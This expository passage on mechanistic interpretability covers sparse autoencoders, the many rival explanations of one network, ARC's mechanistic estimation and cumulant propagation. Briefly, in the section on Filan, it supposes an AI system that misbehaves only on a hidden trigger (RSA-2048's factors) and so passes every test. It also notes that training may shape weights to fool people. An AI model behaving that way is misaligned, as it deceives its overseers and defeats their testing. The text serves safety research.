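Explanations may score poorly partly because researchers are working with the wrong parts of the network. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads can have more than one function. To find better parts, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as recovering the separate features that overlap in the same neurons because of superposition. Anthropic found its 4,000-odd features this way.

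The autoencoder first turns the list of activations **x** into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction **d**<sub>*i*</sub>, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

**x̂** = *f*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + …

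In the basic version, training minimises the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. A heavier penalty gives shorter descriptions but makes **x̂** a worse copy of **x**. The difference between **x** and **x̂** is the reconstruction error, the part of **x** that the features don't explain.

A small residual can have a large effect. Suppose three neurons have activations of 4.2, 2.9 and 1.4, and the autoencoder approximates them as 5 units of the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) plus 1 unit of (0, 0, 1). The rebuilt activations are 4, 3 and 1. The squared error is 0.21, less than 1 per cent of the original activations' squared length of 28.01. But if a later neuron responds only when the third value is above 1.2, it will respond to the original activations but not to the rebuilt ones.

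Researchers lose more when they keep only the features that seem to matter for one behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports the faithfulness of circuits built from features, on sentences whose grammar is ambiguous at first. A circuit that perfectly matched the full model would score 1. Two circuits in one of Google's Gemma models scored 0.07 and 0.23, so the first left 93 per cent of the measured effect unexplained. A circuit in the much smaller Pythia-70m scored 3.48, meaning it preferred one continuation more than three times as strongly as the full model did. Removing parts that counteract the rest can produce a score above 1, as in the "exclusive or" network. Adding features moved the scores towards 1 slowly and unevenly, and each addition makes an explanation harder to read. Attribution graphs, which trace a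 single output back through features of this kind, leave a similar gap between the explanation and the model.

The features depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature splitting, where one setting yields a few broad features and another yields many narrow ones. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from different random values.

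### Thousands of explanations for one network

If several explanations pass the same checks, passing cannot show which of them is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on "exclusive or" to count such explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could try every possible circuit.

They began by finding circuits and then interpreting them. They deleted every combination of neurons and connections in turn and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

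They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Many algorithms compute "exclusive or". One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" or "second but not first". The researchers assigned an algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons, swapped activations between inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

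The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

"Exclusive or" has only four basic inputs, though, which do little to rule out rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, then levelled off after four gates. A language model has to do far more with its weights, which might rule out more explanations. Nobody has shown that it does, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should demonstrate it.

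Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, and these descriptions are compatible. This is a good answer to feature splitting, where a broad feature and its narrower versions may all be useful. It is less convincing for the "exclusive or" results, because those explanations describe the same behaviour at the same level but give different accounts of the steps the network takes.

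Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about a method that searches for an algorithm's steps in a network's activations. Critics showed that the method's interventions might activate a "dormant pathway", a route the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Defenders replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the network. That defence works for inputs like the ones they tested. Two explanations that agree on those inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones, as the "both" detector and the real neuron did at 40 and 60.

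### Neuroscience's tools on a microprocessor

Another way to judge a method is to use it on something people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip and built a simulation of it, which gave Jonas and Kording access to all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip as neuroscientists would analyse a brain.

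They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each essential to exactly one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that some of them are dedicated to *Donkey Kong*.

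Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy that engineers use to explain the chip, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions one after another.

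The study gives clear reason to be careful with ablation, but running a whole game is a very broad behaviour. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. Researchers can exert similar control when studying networks, as Wang and colleagues did by choosing a single sentence pattern. Jonas and Kording also point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Knowing what to search for is harder in interpretability, because nobody can supply a list of the concepts a language model uses.

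Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks rather than on a microprocessor, because networks are more like brains and just as open to inspection. Neuroscientists have long paid attention to cells that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, but several studies of artificial networks found that such selectivity mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

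Jonas and Kording wanted a test system with a known answer, but Lindsay thinks not knowing how a trained network works is an advantage, because people who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing. Lindsay wants researchers to use a method to form a hypothesis, then design new experiments that could prove it wrong. This guards against wishful thinking, but only as well as the experiments can rule out wrong explanations. Thousands of explanations survived every experiment that Méloux and colleagues ran on their "exclusive or" network.

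### Where the three tests go further

Ablation, patching and causal scrubbing can establish that a part of a network affects its behaviour, on average, on the inputs that researchers try. All three require running the network, often thousands of times, which the prediction test does not allow. In short, the GPT-2 circuit finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. That summary is enough to predict "Mary", but not to work out that the average gap will be 3.56 or that the model will score the wrong name higher 0.7 per cent of the time.

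The error test concerns that 0.7 per cent, which an average over all sentences hides. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find a weakness. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. But some heads reacted to the extra "Mary" in a way their analysis did not cover, so they could not fully explain the failures. They also admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

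For the safety test, the parts that an explanation leaves out matter as much as the parts it includes. Researchers who find a circuit that recovers 87 per cent of a behaviour still do not know what the other 13 per cent might do on an untested input. They also cannot assume that a part that seems idle will stay idle. Wang and colleagues disabled the heads in GPT-2 that normally move the name to the output, and only then discovered that backup heads could do it instead.

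## Predicting behaviour without running the network

In the prediction test, "behaviour" can mean the output for one input, the general pattern on a new kind of input, or an average over many inputs. An explanation may help predict one of these but not the others. The test also needs an accuracy threshold and a time limit, because anyone with unlimited time could answer any question about a network by working through every possible input.

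### One output, a pattern or an average

The best-known version of the test appears in Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which called a model simulatable if a person could take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton pointed out that this depends on a model's size as well as its type, so a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree.

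The small "exclusive or" network is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone can do its arithmetic on paper. GPT-2 small isn't, because it has about 124 million weights, and a person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need nearly four years to produce a single word. But doing the arithmetic by hand is still running the network, so simulatability doesn't show that anyone has found a way to predict the network's behaviour without running it.

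Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim came closer to the prediction test a year later, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They proposed giving people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a variant, people also see the output and say how the input must change to produce a different one. Someone who knows the tent-shaped description of the "exclusive or" network can do both. For example, inputs of 40 and 60 give −98, and to get 1 instead, their sum must fall to 1.

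Predicting a general pattern takes less precision. Wang and colleagues, for example, could guess from their GPT-2 circuit that adding a second "Mary" to the prompt would cause errors, but not how often.

How often a model goes wrong is an average over many inputs. For rare behaviour, that average is a small probability, such as one in a billion. Predicting single outputs is little help in finding it, because someone who could predict the output for any input would still have to sample inputs. The average doesn't help predict single outputs either, since a user may know that a network is wrong on a quarter of its inputs without knowing which ones.

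### Judging a system before it acts

Running a network usually takes little compute and always shows what it does on that input, so predicting its behaviour without running it needs a justification. Daniel Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020) gives one based on safety. Developers train a system on situations they can simulate, and Filan expects these to differ from the ones it will meet in use. For example, it would be hard to simulate everything that might happen to the chief executive of Amazon. A system in use also changes its surroundings, and other people may learn to exploit it.

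Some situations cannot appear in training. For example, nobody in 2020 knew the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A system that misbehaved only when given those factors would have passed every test developers could set.

Filan therefore wants developers to judge a system "zero-shot", before it can do harm, which restricts how they can define danger. One proposal defines an agent as a system that people can't usefully predict from its mechanics but can predict by assuming it pursues an objective. Filan rejects this because it depends on the observer's beliefs and on how the system behaves once it is running. He asks instead for structural definitions, which refer only to facts that developers can easily find out beforehand.

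Filan objects to the alternative of building slightly stronger systems one at a time, watching each of them, and stopping when a problem appears. He argues that there will always be a first use of a system at a given level of power, and that problems may arrive suddenly. He also concedes that his own approach may be impossible, because the necessary information might take impractically long to extract from a network and nobody has a satisfactory computational definition of "belief" or "optimisation".

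In the comments on Filan's post, another researcher pointed out that many interpretability techniques compute a network's outputs, and asked why this doesn't count as running it. Filan answered that a run counts only if the outputs reach something that could cause a catastrophe, such as an internet connection or a screen with a person watching. He would accept runs in a sealed environment if the network's behaviour there was informative about its behaviour outside.

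That condition is hard to meet, since Filan's argument starts from doubt that test situations represent real ones. Sealing the environment prevents accidents during the test, but developers still have to generalise from tested situations to untested ones. A stricter reading of "without running the network" would forbid that generalisation but allow the runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, has tried to formalise this reading mathematically.

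### Deducing an average

Mathematicians often estimate quantities that they cannot prove. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates them, a reasonable guess is 4.5 for each digit and therefore 90 for their sum. The first digit turns out to be 5, so the estimate rises to

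5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

Learning one digit gives no reason to change the guess for the other nineteen. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90, and once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Someone who treated the first digit, 5, as representative would have multiplied it by 20 and guessed 100.

Christiano and colleagues call an algorithm that works like this a heuristic estimator and compare it to a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and uses those arguments to estimate the expression's value. Neither has to come up with the proof or arguments itself.

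The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, applies the same rule to networks and calls such estimates mechanistic. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on a hundred inputs, each *n* bits long, gives 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because the runs show the output for only a hundred of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs and no argument connects those to the rest. If the inputs are 20 bits long, the estimate is about 0.0001.

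This seems perverse, because a hundred random inputs would be very unlikely to all give 1 unless most other inputs did too. ARC accepts that random samples are usually representative, but objects that sampling shows there is a reason for the pattern without showing what it is. ARC believes that if the network does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation may answer 1. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes this as the difference between inductive reasoning, which generalises from cases, and deductive reasoning, which has to identify why a generalisation holds.

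The rule also applies to the parts of a network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of a neuron in layer 6 whose activity correlates with that of a neuron in layer 8 on 100 samples. A mechanistic method must not assume that the correlation holds on other inputs. Researchers who find circuits by patching usually make a similar assumption, because they average the effects of their patches over test sentences and expect the result to hold for similar sentences. Much of what the field calls mechanistic interpretability is therefore not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

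A mechanistic estimator may still choose at random what to check. Suppose we score each number up to 2<sup>30</sup> as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we estimate the average score to find out which kind is more common. A sampling estimator checks *m* random numbers and divides their total score by *m*. ARC's mechanistic estimator divides the same total by 2<sup>30</sup>, because it keeps an initial estimate of 0 for every unchecked number.

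Real inputs are harder to handle because nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. ARC allows researchers to estimate these frequencies by sampling inputs. It argues that training has shaped the network's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve whose centre is unknown, a researcher could estimate the centre from samples and then deduce the network's average output over the whole curve.

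### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well if it has the right explanation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The first version in *Competing with sampling* concerns a network *M*<sub>θ</sub>, with architecture *M* and weights θ, that turns an *n*-bit input *x* into a number. The goal is to estimate E[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)], its average output over all inputs. The principle has four ingredients besides the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic:

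| Ingredient | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | *G*<sub>*M*</sub>(θ, π, ε) | An algorithm that takes the weights, an explanation and a tolerance, and returns an estimate |
| Explanation | size(π) ≤ O(size(θ)) | A string of bits whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights |
| Time limit | O(Time(*M*<sub>θ</sub>)/ε²) | At most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs |
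| Error bound | (*G*<sub>*M*</sub>(θ, π, ε) − E[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)])² ≤ ε² Var[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)] | A squared error no larger than sampling would be expected to make with 1/ε² inputs |

The same estimator must work for all possible weights of an architecture, and each set of weights has one explanation that must work for every tolerance.

The "exclusive or" network illustrates the bound, although its inputs here are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of strings of bits. Let *M*<sub>θ</sub> be 1 when the network's rounded answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average of *M*<sub>θ</sub> is the error rate, 0.25, and its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. At a tolerance of 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error must not exceed 0.0001 × 0.1875. This allows an error of about 0.43 percentage points, whereas an estimate deduced from the tent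 is exact.

ARC expects that an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, since only the estimator, not a person, has to use it. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for such an object, but he likes the definition because it ties an explanation to a practical use, whereas ARC had struggled to say why its earlier formal criteria mattered. A network could therefore pass this version of the prediction test while falling far short of Lipton's standard.

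ARC's case for the principle can be illustrated with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its average output should be 0.5 by a rough argument, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause in the circuit's structure, and describes two possible causes.

Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same bits, as in "(*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>) and (*x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>)". This expression is true only when all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. Treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16, because each is true a quarter of the time. With an explanation that identifies the shared bit, we can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

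Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first 10 bits and happen to be 1 for about 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. The explanation is then that the other 90 bits make no difference. The estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings, and the explanation justifies applying each result to every input that begins with the same 10 bits.

If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the settings and treat each of the rest as equally likely to go either way. Its typical error will be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. ARC claims only to match sampling in general because improvements can be this modest. Some of what a network does may have no explanation shorter than a list of cases. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every possible network will do far better on trained ones, which have much more structure, but this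 doesn't follow from the principle.

Without the word "mechanistic", the conjecture would be almost trivial, because sampling meets the time limit and, on average, the error bound. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but they have no definition that an outsider could apply. Until they have one, nobody can prove or refute the conjecture in its general form.

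### One in a million, three times over

Structure helps most with rare events. ARC imagines a program that checks a model's output and returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. The probability of all three is therefore

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

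Sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to produce the event once, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs per second. Estimating the probability of each of the three conditions separately would take about a million runs per condition, or three seconds in total at the same speed. These estimates would be rough, since each condition would occur only about once in its million runs, but understanding why each condition holds could improve them.

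The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that when one condition holds, each of the others holds one time in a thousand. All three then hold together with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>, a million times the estimate. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because they would probably not include a single input on which even two conditions held together. The explanation therefore has to establish independence from the structure of the model, which is much harder than multiplying three probabilities. ARC wants such estimates mainly for the safety test, where the rare event would be a catastrophe.

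### Explanations that just state the answer

ARC points out a loophole in this first version of the principle, which is that an explanation could satisfy it without explaining anything. The explanation could just state the average, and the estimator would copy it out. Such an explanation would be short, fast to use and perfectly accurate.

ARC's remedy is to split the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and to choose the context at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must then give the average output for that context, and the error bound becomes

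E<sub>*c*</sub>[(*G*<sub>*M*</sub>(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E<sub>*c*</sub>[Var<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)]]

The squared error, averaged over contexts, must be no larger than that of sampling. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> different answers, far too many to list in an explanation roughly as large as the network.

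The "exclusive or" network shows how this works. Let the context be the first input and the remainder the second, both between 0 and 1. The overall average output is 2/3, but when the first input is *c*, the average is

1/2 + *c* − *c*²

This is 0.5 when *c* is 0, and 0.75 when *c* is 0.5. The tent gives the right answer for every context. An explanation that consists only of the number 2/3 has an average squared error of 1/180, while the average variance is 1/20. It is therefore exactly as accurate as sampling with nine runs, and less accurate than sampling with ten.

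The bound applies only on average over contexts. ARC says that requiring accuracy for every context would be too much, because a context could encode an arbitrary program and the explanation cannot depend on which one. An estimator can therefore satisfy the principle and still be badly wrong in a few contexts. This is tolerable for predicting typical behaviour, but worrying if those few contexts are the dangerous ones.

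### Finding the explanation

Under the principle, an explanation exists, but it is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version. Training starts from a string of random bits that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. A second algorithm receives the same bits and builds the explanation during training, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the two take equally long, producing a network with its explanation takes twice the computing time of training alone, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

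Predicting a network's behaviour without running it may require observing its training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from reading it than from running it. ARC says that if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore restate the conjecture for an estimator with access to the training history, or whatever other process selected the weights.

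The estimator does not have to verify the explanation. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average. An algorithm with access to the search can identify the network as unusual, but may have no short way to prove it. ARC accepts the result without proof because the error bound in this version already covers the average training run. Requiring proof would mean allowing the estimator more time, by a factor of the network's size. Even for the addition network, which has 225,000 weights, that factor would be very large.

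The most ambitious variant replaces the network with a universal computer, which can run any program, and stops each program after a million steps. A single estimator would have to work for every such program, given a suitable explanation of it. Success would show that the approach can work in principle for every other architecture too. ARC's results so far cover much narrower cases, mainly networks with random weights.

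### Is there always a shortcut?

For some systems, there may be no faster way to find out what they do than to run them. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility in *Can AI Solve Science?*. He argues that the computations people use to predict a system are, at best, as sophisticated as the system's own, so in general nobody can predict its behaviour faster than by running it.

Wolfram's standard examples of irreducible systems are cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change colour according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some rules produce patterns so complicated that people can't see what comes next. Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of one automaton, then had it continue patterns it had not seen. It usually got the simple parts right but the complicated parts only roughly so. This result covers only one network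 that learned from examples, and a cleverer method might do better. Wolfram also says that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with limited effort, and that science mostly studies these.

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues from irreducibility against trying to predict advanced AI from its internal details. It compares an AI agent in a complicated environment to an ecosystem, and concludes that the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it in that exact environment. As a warning, it cites the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion without producing a causally accurate model of the brain. The post concedes that coarse predictions are sometimes possible, as when the gas law is used to calculate pressure without tracking individual molecules, but expects them to be limited in scope.

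Several researchers replied that they want coarse predictions. One used the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. This example slightly overstates how much knowing the mechanism helps, since most people's confidence in AlphaZero comes from its record, which is inductive evidence. The researcher therefore imagined a chess network that nobody had run. If an observer found from its internals that it searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions, they could make an educated guess that it played well.

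Another reply was that the argument "proves much too much". People are presumably as irreducible as any network, yet they predict each other fairly well from their goals and habits. *The limited upside of interpretability* accepted this, but doubted that anyone could read an agent's intentions from its internal data reliably enough to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar environment. A third researcher objected to treating predictability as all or nothing. Chemists predict new cases well and ecologists predict them badly, and it is hard to know in advance which group interpretability researchers will resemble.

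Irreducibility is a strong objection to predicting every output by a shortcut, which the matching sampling principle doesn't require. The principle's time limit always allows at least one run, so the estimator can answer a question about a single input by running the network on it, which counts as a deduction about that input. For an average, the principle requires no more accuracy than sampling gives. That accuracy doesn't depend on how complicated each run is, so complexity alone can't make an average impossible to estimate.

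Irreducibility could still prevent us from reaching the same estimate by deduction. Wolfram's pockets of reducibility always exist, but the average someone cares about may not lie in one. ARC conjectures that it always does, or at least that deduction never does worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that a suitable algorithm could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies. They also propose testing it on the average behaviour of cellular automata, the systems that gave Wolfram the idea of irreducibility.

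## What has been predicted from the weights alone

For a single neuron, a few lines of algebra give the average output. Take a ReLU neuron that multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. Suppose each input independently follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum *z* then follows a bell curve too, with average 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, so the average output is

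∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *z* · e<sup>−*z*²/50</sup> / (5√(2π)) d*z* = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

The output has a variance of about 8.52, so the average of *N* sampled runs is typically off by √(8.52/*N*), and reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 85,000 runs. The formula for one neuron dates back at least to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999, according to Wu and colleagues, who extended this kind of calculation to whole networks in 2026.

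### Passing a distribution through many layers

The formula works because *z* follows a bell curve exactly. Neurons in the next layer are harder to analyse because they receive the outputs of ReLUs, which here are zero half the time. Suppose a second neuron multiplies the same two inputs by 4 and −3, which makes its sum independent of the first neuron's. A third neuron subtracts the second's output from the first's and applies another ReLU. If we treat the difference as a bell curve with the correct average (0) and standard deviation (4.13), the formula gives 1.65. The true average is 5/(2√π), or about 1.41. The estimate is 17 per cent too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve; for example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time.

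Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the average and the second is the variance. When there are several variables, the second-order cumulants also include covariances, which measure how two variables move together. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. In the example, the third is zero by symmetry, and correcting for the fourth lowers the estimate from 1.65 to 1.56.

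Wide layers need much less correction, because the sum of many independent terms roughly follows a bell curve. If the last neuron added 128 outputs of this kind and subtracted another 128, all independent, the uncorrected estimate would be off by about 0.04 per cent.

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, applies this reasoning to a whole network without running it on any input. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the variances are 1 and all other cumulants are zero. The algorithm then calculates exactly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants. It approximates the effect of the ReLU by calculating the new cumulants from an infinite series and dropping the terms expected to be small. It repeats both steps for every layer, and the first cumulant at the end is its estimate of the average output.

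The user chooses the highest order of cumulant to track. Each extra order improves the estimate but takes much more computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants.

### Beating sampling on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In these networks, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The algorithm had to estimate each network's average output from its weights. Most theory of wide networks instead describes average behaviour across all possible draws of the random weights, which gives little information about any one network.

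The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Sampling with evenly spread inputs instead of random ones improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of ten at most.

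They also proved that the advantage grows with width. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error *ε*, the two methods need

sampling: time proportional to *n*²/*ε*²

cumulant propagation: time proportional to *n*/*ε*²

where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLU is not, but the experiments with ReLU networks agreed with it.

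An earlier form of cumulant propagation would have failed this comparison. The covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is small, so the algorithm can safely drop terms that contain high powers of it. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues handled terms with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

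These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

### Rare outputs

The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. If an event has a probability below 1/*N*, then *N* random runs will usually miss it, and when one does find it, the estimated probability will be far too high. Guessing zero gives a lower average squared error than sampling.

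Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a threshold, so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability that the value exceeded 3. They allowed the algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network would take. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than sampling could handle with the same amount of arithmetic, the algorithm's typical error was less than 30 per cent of the probability. It outperformed all the alternatives they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than sampling could handle.

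ARC's earlier experiments on trained language models, which Hilton described in a 2025 talk, had gone less well. In 2024, he and Gabriel Wu fed sequences of independently chosen word pieces to small transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. They picked a word at random, such as "tree", and tried to estimate how often the model would rank it as the most likely next word. Each method had a budget of about 100,000 runs. The true probabilities, which the researchers found by running each model a billion times, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

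Their best method based on the model's internals was "quadratic logit decomposition". It runs the model on a batch of inputs, splits the final activations for each input into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, some of which may produce "tree" even if none of the original runs did. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

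Quadratic logit decomposition beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a triggering word appears in one input in a million, a researcher can put it in one in a hundred and count each resulting event as 1/10,000 of an event. This works well when someone can tell which inputs make the event more likely. A member of Hilton's audience questioned whether quadratic logit decomposition really used the model's internals, since it uses only the end of the computation. Hilton agreed that the distinction was somewhat arbitrary and said he hoped for methods that made far more use of the intermediate layers. After these experiments, ARC turned to random networks, where it could make theoretical progress.

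### Deeper networks

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate with depth because each layer's calculation starts from the previous layer's approximation, so errors build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons each, its squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>. When *K* is 4, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 16. In their experiments with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, tracking fourth-order cumulants was less efficient than sampling. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or for narrow networks when the target error is very small.

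In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve the method. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants could use any technique, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid it. The first round with prizes used networks of 32 layers with 256 neurons each. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks of 16 layers with 1,024 neurons each, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

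Cumulant propagation did much better on the new shape. In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo reported that it scored about 200 times better than pure sampling, on a measure that combines error with the amount of computation used. The Claude language model wrote the code under 504aldo's direction. The estimator also relies on a table of 16 constants that 504aldo fitted to eight of the contest's public networks. It therefore assumes that a pattern found in those networks will hold in others, which strict deduction would not allow.

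Another contestant, the blogger jamesrahenry, found that formulas stop beating sampling at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, and at more than 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide. The networks in the first prize round had a width and depth almost exactly at this boundary. Its exact position depends on the version of each method and the computing budget, but the pattern agrees with Wu and colleagues' analysis. The blog also reports that two teams improved the formulas' answers threefold by multiplying them by about 0.992, but nobody could explain why this worked, so the improvement added no understanding of the networks.

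### Other random problems and a failed conjecture

ARC has matched sampling on several other problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers three of them. One is estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random list of logical conditions. None of the problems involves anything learned, so they too resemble untrained networks.

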